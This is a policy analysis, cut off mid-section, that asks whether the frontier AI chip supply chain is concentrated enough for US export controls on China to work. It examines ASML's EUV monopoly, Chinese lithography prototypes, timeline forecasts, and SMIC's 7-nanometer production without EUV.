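# Is the Supply of Frontier AI Chips Still Concentrated Enough for Export Controls to Work?

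## The concentration condition and how an AI chip is made

Export controls are government rules that bar firms from selling certain goods abroad or require them to apply for a license first. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to AI accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic when companies train and run AI systems, and to the machines and software used to make those chips. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea among the partners in the restrictions. The industry is concentrated in roughly the same countries.

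The policy rests on the assumption that a handful of firms make things that China can't buy elsewhere or make for itself soon enough. Whether that still holds in late 2026 depends on the part of the chip.

### Why few suppliers make a control easier

To keep a good from a particular buyer, a government has to know who makes it and get every maker to refuse. A government can manage this with three suppliers, but if there are three hundred, one of them will sell.

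*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) places this in a wider argument that four properties of AI hardware let governments regulate AI through it. AI chips in bulk are detectable because they sit in large buildings that draw a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. They are quantifiable because an official can count them and look up their rated speed. The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain, which strengthens the other three. For example, a regulator who wants to know where the chips went can start with the company that made nearly all of them. Supply is also inelastic because producers cannot raise output quickly and newcomers face very high costs, so a refused buyer cannot simply turn to another supplier. The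 paper warns that these market conditions could change.

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines concentration in international politics through networks in which most of the traffic runs through one or a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). A state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can compel the hub's owner, and if the hubs lie in several countries, those countries may have to act together. The paper's two cases differ on these points. SWIFT, the messaging system through which some 11,000 financial institutions send each other payment instructions, has its headquarters near Brussels. The US and its European allies could read SWIFT's traffic and expel a country from it, so long as they agreed. On the internet, the US did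 not need its allies' agreement to make the hub companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting other states off.

Neither case is about chips, and the argument carries over only in part. SWIFT is hard to replace because everyone uses it, so a rival would have to persuade thousands of banks to switch together. A Chinese chipmaker only needs a product good enough for buyers at home, who may have nothing else to choose from, even if no customer leaves TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. The hubs of the chip industry are protected mostly because they are extremely hard to copy, and that protection can weaken with time and money. As a precedent, Farrell and Newman mention Britain's stranglehold on submarine communication cables before the First World War, to which Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

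### The test in three parts

In a supply chain, a chokepoint is a stage at which refusal by one or a few suppliers stops or slows everything after it. For a control on such a stage to work well, the input has to meet what amounts to a concentration condition:

1. Few suppliers make it.
2. Cooperating governments have authority over those suppliers.
3. The target has no adequate substitute, at volume, in the period that matters.

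The second part can fail even when the first holds fully. ASML, the only company that sells the most advanced lithography machines, is Dutch, and the Dutch government licenses its exports. If the US government wants a stricter rule, it has to persuade or threaten the Dutch government, or stretch American law to cover goods made abroad.

Most of the difficulty is in the third part, and each of its qualifiers matters. An electron-beam lithography machine called Xizhi shows why "at volume" is needed. The city government of Hangzhou announced the machine and claimed that it could draw lines 8 nanometers wide. CSIS explains that this changes little for AI chips because Xizhi draws a circuit point by point, while a conventional machine projects a whole pattern at once. Xizhi may be useful for research and for making masks, but it is too slow to make chips at volume.

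The length of "the period that matters" depends on a government's goals, and market data can't show which goal is right. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses the time ASML took as a base rate. It forecasts that China will have machines in the mid-2030s that can replace ASML's older advanced models in mass production, and machines that can replace the newest kind in the late 2030s. Those dates are late enough for a government that cares about the next five years, but too early for one that hopes to preserve a gap for a generation.

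### From design to server

The suppliers are easiest to identify by following one product, Nvidia's Blackwell, a recent generation of accelerators. According to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia, an American company, had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that most accelerators descend from). Nvidia designs the chip but owns no chip factory. Its finished design is, in effect, a very large set of drawings, one for each layer of the circuit. Each drawing goes onto a mask, a plate that works roughly like a stencil for light.

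The factory begins with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon 30 centimeters across. A lithography machine uses light to print the mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other tools etch the pattern in, deposit new material and clean the surface, and the cycle repeats many times to build up the layers. Two kinds of lithography matter for AI chips. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines print with light of 193 nanometers through a film of water. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines print with light of 13.5 nanometers, which gives much finer lines in a single pass. A factory without EUV can still make fine layers through multipatterning, which builds each layer out of several coarser printing or etching steps, but this takes longer, costs more and adds chances for error. ASML is the only seller of EUV machines and has 98.7 percent of the market for immersion DUV, according to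 AI Futures Project. Nikon of Japan is the other firm that has made immersion machines commercially.

TSMC, which runs the factory, sells each generation of its manufacturing process as a node, with a name such as "7 nm" or "3 nm". A smaller number means a more advanced process. The numbers once referred to the size of features on the chip but are now just labels. TSMC began production at 7 nm in 2018, used EUV for 5 nm in 2020 and now makes chips at 2 nm. The number of transistors per square millimeter is a better measure. The research group Epoch AI puts it at about 224 million for the TSMC process behind Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and at 113 million for the best process that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has in mass production.

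When the layers are complete, the factory cuts the wafer into dies, each a single piece of silicon with one copy of the circuit. Some of them do not work. The share that does is the yield, and it depends heavily on size, because a stray defect that lands on a large die ruins more silicon than one that lands on a small die. If defects fall at random, the simplest model gives

yield = e^(−D × A)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose, purely for illustration, that D is 0.2 per square centimeter. A die of 665 square millimeters then has a yield of about 26 percent, and one of 400 square millimeters about 45 percent. (Real factories do better than the formula, since designers build in spare parts and switch off broken ones.) These two sizes are Huawei's. By Epoch AI's account, its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of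 around 665 square millimeters, many of them reportedly from TSMC. For the Ascend 950 of 2026, which depends much more on SMIC's less mature process, Huawei went down to two dies of around 400. Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason.

The logic die does the calculations, but ordinary memory cannot supply it with data fast enough. Accelerators therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies placed right beside the logic die. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM.

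The next step is advanced packaging. A single logic die can be no larger than about 850 square millimeters, so designers who want more computing power put several dies in one package. Blackwell joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with no transistors. The interposer's dense copper wiring carries thousands of data lines over very short distances. TSMC does this work too. Mistakes are expensive because one faulty joint can ruin good logic and good memory together.

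Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then mount the finished chips in servers and racks. Nvidia's NVL72 system links 72 of its GPUs closely enough to work on one problem. Huawei's competing system, the CloudMatrix 384, spreads 384 Ascend chips over 16 racks, using more chips to compensate for the weaker performance of each one.

| Stage | Main suppliers outside China | Where Huawei gets it |
|---|---|---|
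| Design | Nvidia (US) | Its own designers |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands); Nikon (Japan) for DUV only | ASML immersion DUV machines in Chinese factories; domestic machines in testing |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC; also a stockpile of TSMC-made dies |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | CXMT and XMC (China); stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM; slower memory of other types |
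| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Chinese packaging firms |
| Servers | Foxconn and others, to Nvidia's designs | Huawei |

The right-hand column includes a good deal of foreign hardware. A teardown of the 910C cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, so even China's flagship substitute used parts from the suppliers it was meant to let China do without.

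### Putting a number on concentration

Economists' standard measure for the first part of the test is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Albert Hirschman proposed it in 1945 in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, a book about how states use trade as an instrument of power. His version was the square root of the one used today. Conversable Economist's *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2020) quotes the economist Gideon Rosenbluth, who admitted that his own paper had probably caused the mistake of crediting Orris Herfindahl alone.

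Competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* defines it as the sum of the squares of each firm's market share in percent.

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with a great many small firms comes out near zero, and a monopoly at 100² = 10,000. The US agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. For immersion DUV lithography, with ASML at 98.7 percent and the remaining 1.3 percent assigned to Nikon, the sum is

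98.7² + 1.3² = 9,741.7 + 1.7 ≈ 9,743.

EUV lithography has one seller and scores 10,000 on the index, practically the same as DUV, but China's access to the two is very different. China has never received an EUV machine from ASML. AI Futures Project reports that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, and that Chinese buyers can still get one immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, under Dutch licenses. SMIC makes 7-nanometer chips on ASML machines. The index counts only current sales, so it leaves out machines already installed in Chinese factories.

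Concentration also depends on how the market is defined. Only a few companies make HBM. But Huawei, short of HBM, seems to have designed one version of the Ascend 950 around a cheaper and slower type of memory, and reserved its HBM for another version. One could not have predicted this substitution from HBM market shares, and how much it helps depends on engineering.

The index also leaves out governments. Three equal suppliers would score about 3,333, a third of EUV's figure, but a refusal to sell could still be nearly complete if all three answer to two governments that agree with each other. A monopolist might go on selling if its government is reluctant to restrict sales. A high score is therefore good evidence on the first part of the test but little evidence on the other two.

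### Keeping a lead, or setting a limit

How much substitution is too much depends on what the control is for. One possible aim is to keep the United States and its partners well ahead of China in computing power, however much China builds. The other is to keep China below the amount of computing power it would need to do a particular thing, regardless of what other countries have.

Official and expert descriptions tend to conflate the relative and absolute aims. CSIS writes that the intent is to keep China behind in computing capacity, which is a relative aim. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the goal as limiting Chinese companies' ability to get the computing power that frontier models require, which sounds absolute.

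Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 show how much the two can differ. They measure output in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip that began shipping in 2022) that would have the same total rated arithmetic speed. Huawei's estimated output this year is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, which is a good result for anyone with a relative aim.

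In absolute terms, 880,000 is a lot. In early 2024 Sastry and colleagues cited an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s as an example of a large AI supercomputer. One year of Huawei's production equals 44 such clusters. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no publicly known model had reached when Sastry and colleagues wrote. An H100 performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output, running at 30 percent of its rated speed, would reach that threshold in about three weeks. This calculation overstates what the chips can do, because about half of them have slower memory and suit only one stage of running a finished model, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. Still, a control meant to keep China under the 2023 threshold would have failed by now, and by a wide margin.

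Time also affects the two aims differently. Huawei's output nearly doubles from 800,000 units in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026, but a relative lead can survive that as long as Nvidia's growth keeps pace. Nvidia's growth does not help maintain an absolute limit, which becomes harder to hold as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Every leak also counts against the limit, including stockpiles, smuggled chips and the Nvidia sales that Washington licenses. The third part of the test is therefore much easier to pass for a government that wants a lead than for one that wants an absolute limit.

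### The controls from 2019 to 2026

Morrison Foerster describes the long-run trend as expansion "in fits and starts". The main steps are these.

- 2019: After pressure from the US, the Netherlands blocks the sale of an EUV machine to China. Export controls have kept all others out since then, and later rounds stop many of ASML's more advanced DUV models as well.
- October 7, 2022: The US prohibits the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organizations, and restricts the equipment and software for making advanced chips.
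- October 17, 2023: The US updates these rules.
- December 2024: The US adds high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled goods.
- January 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips with different tiers of countries. In May the Trump administration announces that it will not enforce it.
- September 2025: The Affiliates Rule extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates. The government suspends it in November for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to January 10, 2027.
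- November 19, 2026: A new US rule takes effect on remote access, the practice of renting chips in a data center abroad instead of importing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the closing of that route as its purpose. Exporters now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The amount is equal to roughly 750 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers, tightens the checks that chip factories must make on their customers, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
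- Pending in December 2026: The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The Dutch parliament has written to Congress asking it to think again, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026), on the ground that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it is meant to protect.

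## EUV lithography and ASML's monopoly

EUV lithography comes closer than any other input to an AI chip to fully meeting the concentration condition. ASML is the only seller, and export controls have so far kept its EUV machines out of China. It is still unclear how long China will need to build its own machine, which depends on what it has available to copy.

### From a drop of tin to a printed wafer

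An EUV machine makes its light from tin plasma, because the lasers that chip factories use cannot emit at 13.5 nanometers. ASML's *Light and lasers* describes the method. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometers across, at 70 meters per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a far stronger pulse then turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have lost electrons. The machine repeats this 50,000 times a second. According to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*, the laser knocks up to 13 electrons off a tin atom, and the plasma gives off a broad spectrum of radiation that includes EUV.

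Only a few percent of the laser's power comes out as usable EUV light, a share known as the conversion efficiency. The carbon-dioxide laser therefore has to deliver more than 20 kilowatts (Laser Focus World, 2017). The flattening pulse is meant to raise the efficiency.

The plasma emits light in all directions. A curved collector mirror gathers the light and sends it into the machine, as TRUMPF's *Generation of EUV radiation using a CO2 high-power laser system and tin* describes. Nearly everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and mirrors replace the lenses used in older lithography. The mirrors must be smooth to less than an atom's thickness. If a mirror were the size of Germany, its highest mountain would be one millimeter tall, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*.

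Even such mirrors absorb some of the light, and the losses compound. If ten mirrors in a row each reflected 70 percent of the light (round numbers, for illustration), only about 3 percent (0.7¹⁰) would remain after the last one. The power of the light source therefore limits how fast the machine can work.

The first group of mirrors shapes the beam and directs it onto the mask, which in an EUV machine is itself a patterned mirror. The reflected light carries the pattern to a second group of mirrors, which shrink it and project it onto the coated wafer. The mask and wafer both move during the exposure. In ASML's newest model, the stage under the wafer holds its position to within a nanometer and corrects it 20,000 times a second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*. The company's main production model, the NXE:3800E, processes 230 wafers an hour, or about one every 16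 seconds.

### What the shorter wavelength buys

The smallest feature that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the size of the feature (for parallel lines, half the distance from one line to the next). λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect, and a larger value means finer detail. The factor k₁ covers everything else in the process, such as the coating and the mask design. Engineers make k₁ as small as they can, but ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit.

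A layer of water between the lens and the wafer gives the best immersion DUV machines a numerical aperture of 1.35, compared with 0.33 for a standard EUV machine. But EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, compared with 193 nm for immersion DUV, so EUV can still print finer features. At the physical limit, the smallest half-pitch a single exposure can print is about 10 nm with EUV and 36 nm with immersion DUV.

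Immersion DUV: R = 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 35.7 nm

EUV: R = 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10.2 nm

Real factories stay somewhat above these figures, but at any given k₁ an EUV machine still prints features about 3.5 times finer. Its wavelength is 14 times shorter, which more than makes up for its far lower aperture. ASML's latest models, known as High-NA, raise the aperture to 0.55 and lower the limit to about 6.1 nanometers.

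Node names are only labels. No lines on a "7 nm" chip are spaced 7 nanometers apart, which is one reason SMIC can make such chips with multipatterning instead of EUV.

### Why there is only one seller

According to AI Futures Project, commercial development of EUV began in 1997 with an industry consortium called EUV LLC, and ASML joined in 1999. Nikon and Canon also tried to develop EUV, but neither built a machine that was profitable for both its maker and its customers. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, shipped its first demonstration tools in 2006, and had a full prototype in 2010 and a machine for volume production in 2017. TSMC and Samsung began selling chips made with EUV in 2019, 13 years after the first demonstration tools shipped. Few companies could have paid for such a long wait, and ASML could only because its future customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung bought stakes in it.

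Much of the delay came from the light source. ASML's engineers tried xenon as the fuel before they settled on tin. Trumpf, a German company that had long made lasers for cutting and welding metal, had to rethink its laser completely to get enough power in the right sequence of pulses. By 2018 ASML had 250-watt sources.

The company's *Strategic report* for 2025 counts 5,100 suppliers. The figure covers all of ASML's products, and presumably most of these firms have competitors. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, but a few of them account for most of the difficulty:

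- Carl Zeiss of Germany makes the mirrors. The optics of one High-NA machine have about 65,000 parts and take a year to produce, Zeiss told Nikkei Asia. Developing them took more than ten million working hours.
- Trumpf makes the drive laser.
- Cymer makes the source in which the laser meets the tin. ASML bought the company in 2013.

ASML owns 24.9 percent of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics, and its contracts bar core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. A competitor therefore cannot assemble a machine around the world's best mirrors and lasers, as ASML did, and has to develop its own equivalents. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. If so, a rival that hires a few engineers gets only part of the knowledge it needs.

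### Sales, prices and a moving target

ASML sold 48 EUV systems in 2025, 44 of them standard machines and four High-NA, up from a total of 44 in 2024, according to *Financial performance* in its 2025 annual report. EUV system sales came to €11.6 billion, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 earnings summary*, which works out to about €242 million per machine.

The list prices in the press are lower. heise online's *Lithography systems* gives €170 million to €200 million for a standard system and around €350 million for High-NA. If the four High-NA machines cost €350 million each, the other 44 must have averaged about €232 million. The NXE:3800E likely explains the difference. In Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML's management told analysts that most of the standard machines sold in 2025 were this model, and that its price had risen along with its speed.

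Demand now exceeds what ASML can build. In October 2026 the company told investors that it had sold its EUV output through 2028 (Sirois, 2026, *Chinese Competitors Aren't Eroding ASML's EUV Core Monopoly*). The ban on EUV sales to China therefore probably costs ASML little for now, since every machine has another buyer. According to the Investing.com report *Are ASML capacity fears overdone?*, management plans capacity for more than 80 systems in 2027.

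EUV machines keep improving. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML has a 1,000-watt light source and sees a clear path to 1,500 watts. TechInsights' *UV's Geopolitical Horizons* reports that Intel is using High-NA machines in volume manufacturing. According to TSMC (2026), ASML and TSMC are also working on larger masks for High-NA machines, with a pilot line due by 2031 and production readiness by 2033. A Chinese machine that matched ASML's 2020 models would be enough for China to exceed an absolute limit on its computing power, but it would do less to close the gap with chipmakers that by then had machines two generations newer.

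American officials have suspected that one EUV machine reached China. ASML denies this and says it has never shipped China any component specially designed for EUV. An internal ASML presentation, described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report*, lists 314 EUV systems in operation worldwide and 26 retired ones, with none in China. In an interview covered on December 2 by the Chinese portal 凤凰网 in *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！* (2026), CEO Christophe Fouquet repeated that the company knows where each machine is and how it is running. The inventory is ASML's own, and the company has a strong interest in having it believed. But an EUV machine weighs 180 tons and travels in several aircraft, so it is much harder to move than loose parts, and it would be hard to run for long without ASML's engineers.

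### What China has built

China's best-known effort to build an EUV machine started from parts. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but at the time of the report it had made no working chips.

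Reuters relied on two people with knowledge of the project, and on others for some details. Its sources described a team of former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, and about 100 recent graduates who take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk. Some parts come from Nikon and Canon. Others come from older ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers through secondhand markets, sometimes using intermediaries who hide the buyer. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The sources blamed the machine's shortcomings largely on its optics, because the team had not been able to get mirrors like those from Zeiss.

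There is no sign of a printed wafer since then. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, a review from the summer of 2026, states that the prototype has not yet exposed a wafer. This claim is slightly stronger than that of Reuters, whose sources spoke only of working chips. Printing a few test lines on a wafer would be a much smaller achievement than making a chip, and the team could have done it in secret. In September 2026, TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* still described a machine that generates light but has produced no chip.

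More is public about Chinese light sources, where three groups have reported numbers.

| Group | Type of source | Reported result | Needed for commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup | Laser-produced plasma | Over 15 W | About 600 W |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | Laser-assisted discharge | About 100 W | About 600 W |
| Lin Nan's group | Laser-produced plasma, with a solid-state laser | 3.42% conversion efficiency | About 5.5% |

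The newest EUV light source is from Langdao, a company founded in 2024, which showed a prototype at a Shanghai trade fair in the fall of 2026 and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), citing the company's product page, reports a 1,000-watt laser, more than 15 watts of EUV light and more than 100 hours of continuous running. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026) adds a conversion efficiency above 2 percent. These figures are consistent, since 2 percent of 1,000 watts is 20 watts, but they are far below what a production machine needs. If a scanner's speed fell in proportion to its light, using 15 watts instead of 600 would slow the NXE:3800E from 230 wafers an hour to about six. The prototype's 100 hours of continuous running is also just over four days, whereas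 a chip factory runs all year.

Harbin's source has more power, but it is a discharge source, a design that ASML rejected. It makes plasma by running a high-voltage current between electrodes, which wear out from the heat and the plasma. TrendForce (2025) reports that Harbin's variant reduces this wear by using a laser for part of the initial heating. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* says that discharge sources are simpler and cheaper, and suitable for inspecting chips. It argues that ASML's approach is better for printing chips because it gives far more light and is far more profitable for the factory. Only one scanner with a discharge source ever shipped, to the Belgian research center imec in 2011.

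Lin Nan was head of light source technology at ASML before he went to the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics. His group's efficiency of 3.42 percent looks like the best of the three results, at over 60 percent of the commercial benchmark. However, EUV output also depends on the laser's power. To produce 600 watts of EUV light at that efficiency, a laser would have to deliver at least 17.5 kilowatts, and in practice more, because some of the light never leaves the source. The laser would also have to hold its timing and aim on every pulse for months.

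Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that meaningful progress would mean a light source that is powerful enough, reliable and does not contaminate the machine too much. None of the three groups has shown all of this. The Shenzhen team's sources saw the mirrors, not the light source, as the worst problem. There are no comparable public figures for Chinese EUV mirrors, so comparisons based on watts and percentages leave out what may be the harder part.

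There are also reasons to discount the announcements. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, interviewed two South Korean professors of materials science. Kim Hyung-joon said that state-funded projects are under pressure to show results, and that publicity attracts new money. Ahn Jin-ho suspected that China wants to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. He said that a Chinese machine of an older type caused excitement a few years ago, but that he has yet to hear of it in mass production. CSIS similarly says that local governments, universities and companies compete for Beijing's attention with good news. These reasons apply much more to Langdao at its trade fair than to Shenzhen, where the participants went to great lengths to keep their machine secret.

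### Dating a Chinese machine from ASML's past

The June 2026 forecast by AI Futures Project and the publication The Substrate uses a demanding milestone, the large-scale commercial use of Chinese EUV machines capable of 5-nanometer production or better. It applies ASML's history to China in two ways.

By one measure, the industry took 23 years to develop EUV, from the founding of EUV LLC in 1997 to TSMC's first commercial 5-nanometer production with EUV in 2020. China's effort has no agreed starting date. It could be 2015, when the government's "Made in China 2025" plan made EUV a goal, or 2021, when Huawei and several new state-backed firms began serious work on it.

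The other way is to find the ASML machine that the Shenzhen prototype most resembles. The forecast uses the demonstration tools that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008 rather than the full prototype of 2010, because the Chinese machine depends so heavily on foreign parts.

| Method | Interval at ASML | Start in China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2015 | 2038 |
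| Industry | 1997 to 2020: 23 years | 2021 | 2044 |
| Product | 2008 to 2020: 12 years | 2025 | 2037 |
| Product | 2006 to 2020: 14 years | 2025 | 2039 |

The forecast starts from the late 2030s because three of the four dates fall between 2037 and 2039. The text then lists reasons to move that estimate earlier or later, but does not give a final date.

The product method's estimate depends heavily on which ASML machine is paired with the Shenzhen machine. If it is paired with ASML's first working prototype, from 2001, the Shenzhen machine would be 19 years from the milestone, which gives 2044. If it is paired with the full prototype of 2010, it would be ten years away, which gives 2035. The estimate can therefore shift by nine years depending on a judgment about one secret machine that outsiders know only from anonymous descriptions.

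The Swiss bank UBS also measures China against ASML, but by patents. Its analysts found Chinese patents on light sources and lasers about as mature as ASML's were in 2004, some 15 years before EUV chips went into mass production. If China took the same 15 years from 2026, it would reach mass production in 2041. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports the bank's September 2026 conclusion that China will have no viable alternative to EUV within ten years. Patents are a rough measure because companies and institutes can file them for many reasons, and these provide little information about mirrors.

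Other dates in circulation are much earlier, though most of them refer to something else.

| Source | What should happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government, according to Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, according to Reuters | The same | 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" EUV machines | By 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV | Not before about 2036 |
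| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use at 5 nm | Late 2030s |

Only the first two conflict, since Reuters' sources offered 2030 as a more realistic date than the government's 2028. Either is compatible with the other three. AI Futures Project points out that "pre-commercial" would describe anything ASML had between 2006 and 2019. Even if the Shenzhen prototype produces a working chip in 2030, large-scale production could still be most of a decade away. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) gives 2028 as the year in which China hopes to begin mass production, but Reuters had written only of working chips. Ahn, whom The Star quotes, thinks a one-off demonstration is possible but a machine for volume manufacturing is unlikely within a decade.

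### Does a follower need as long as a pioneer?

China may be able to develop EUV faster than ASML did because it does not have to invent the technology. It knows that tin works, so it can skip xenon. Decades of research have been published, and former ASML engineers can explain what the papers leave out. People in the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the work would have been nearly impossible without these engineers. Hackers have also broken into ASML more than once. The third round of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion and lists lithography as a target, whereas ASML's suppliers had to invest without knowing whether EUV would ever be profitable. China also has AI tools that ASML did not have in the 2010s. AI can already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and better simulations could replace some experiments, although nobody knows how much time this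 would save.

ASML took 12 to 14 years to get from its demonstration tools to 5-nanometer production. At twice that speed, China would reach that stage in 2031 or 2032. To get there by 2030, it would have to move about two and a half times as fast as ASML did.

Older lithography offers a partial test, which suggests that following others saves much less time than one might think. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), founded in 2002 to build Chinese DUV machines, had state support and was working on a technology that others had already mastered. It built a prototype for 90-nanometer chips in 2011 but has sold very few machines since. An executive at another Chinese equipment maker told Nikkei Asia that one customer's SMEE machine had been in the factory for a year and still did not work properly.

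The comparison isn't entirely fair, because for most of those years Chinese chipmakers could buy from ASML and had no reason to put up with a worse machine and help its maker improve it. Export controls have changed that, and a new state company began building immersion DUV machines in small numbers in 2026. UBS expects high-volume production of those machines within two to five years, well before the mid-2030s, when AI Futures Project expects machines that can make 7-nanometer chips at commercial scale. If UBS is right about DUV, there will be a stronger case that China can catch up faster in EUV too.

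Still, several of the follower's advantages apply to design, and ASML spent much of its 13 years working with TSMC's engineers to find and fix failures on real wafers until the machine was reliable enough to make money. Drawings or stolen files can't replace that work. The Chinese side also starts with weaker partners. Zeiss and Trumpf led their fields before EUV existed, whereas many of China's suppliers grew out of university projects. Chinese firms have hardly begun research on EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, and even in DUV photoresist their share is below 1 percent. SMIC has less experience at the leading edge than TSMC had, and controls on other tools make it harder for SMIC to get the rest of a 5-nanometer line running to test an EUV machine.

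China could also produce EUV light differently from ASML. Researchers at Tsinghua University want to use a particle accelerator with a ring 100 to 150 meters around, which could in principle supply plenty of light without the tin that ASML's source uses. But the project is at an early stage and would replace only the light source. China would still have to make or buy the mirrors, stages and masks.

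### One case

ASML is the only company that has brought EUV to market, so any base rate for EUV rests on a single observation. AI Futures Project acknowledges this and calls its models simple. Its range of 2037 to 2044 understates the uncertainty because it reflects only doubts about which start and end dates to use. One case cannot show how much the duration would vary between companies or countries. If China took 50% longer than ASML did after its demonstration tools, the estimate would be 2043 to 2046.

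Nikon and Canon had as much lithography experience as anyone and worked on EUV, but neither ever sold a production EUV machine. A base rate taken from ASML alone is based on a developer that succeeded and doesn't account for the chance of failure, so the late 2030s may be too early an estimate. The follower's advantages would shorten the timeline, and there is no good way to calculate which effect is larger.

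UBS and AI Futures Project arrive at similar dates, but both measure China against ASML's history, so they would share any error that comes from treating ASML as typical. The judgments of Ahn and Didier Scemama, an analyst at Bank of America, are more independent. Scemama told Nikkei Asia that China might need five, ten or fifteen years and that nobody really knows. He doubted that China's machines would compete with ASML's but thought they would be good enough for China.

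The early 2030s matter most for export controls. To have an EUV machine in large-scale use before 2030, China would have to move faster than any lithography developer has before, and its project has not publicly printed a wafer. From about 2032 on, the estimates depend on how much time China saves by following ASML, and a government planning that far ahead should not treat 2037 as a guarantee. The best early evidence of progress would be wafers from a Chinese EUV machine in a working factory.

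Even that would be the start of a long build-up. AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 EUV machines a year. ASML, with all its suppliers in place, sold 48 in 2025. At that rate, building the 314 machines running today would take six and a half years.

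## SMIC's 7-nanometer chips made without EUV

SMIC has never had an EUV machine, yet it has shipped 7-nanometer chips since 2022 and now makes the processors for Huawei's phones and for the Ascend 950. It prints them on immersion DUV machines that ASML was free to sell to China. China can therefore make fairly advanced chips despite the EUV ban, but the ban has made them more expensive and harder to produce, because DUV machines can't print such fine lines directly.

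### How multipatterning works

In one exposure, an immersion machine can't print parallel lines less than about 72 nanometers apart, measured center to center. The resolution formula gives a physical limit of 36 nanometers for half that distance, called the half-pitch. The tightest lines on SMIC's newest chips are 32 nanometers apart.

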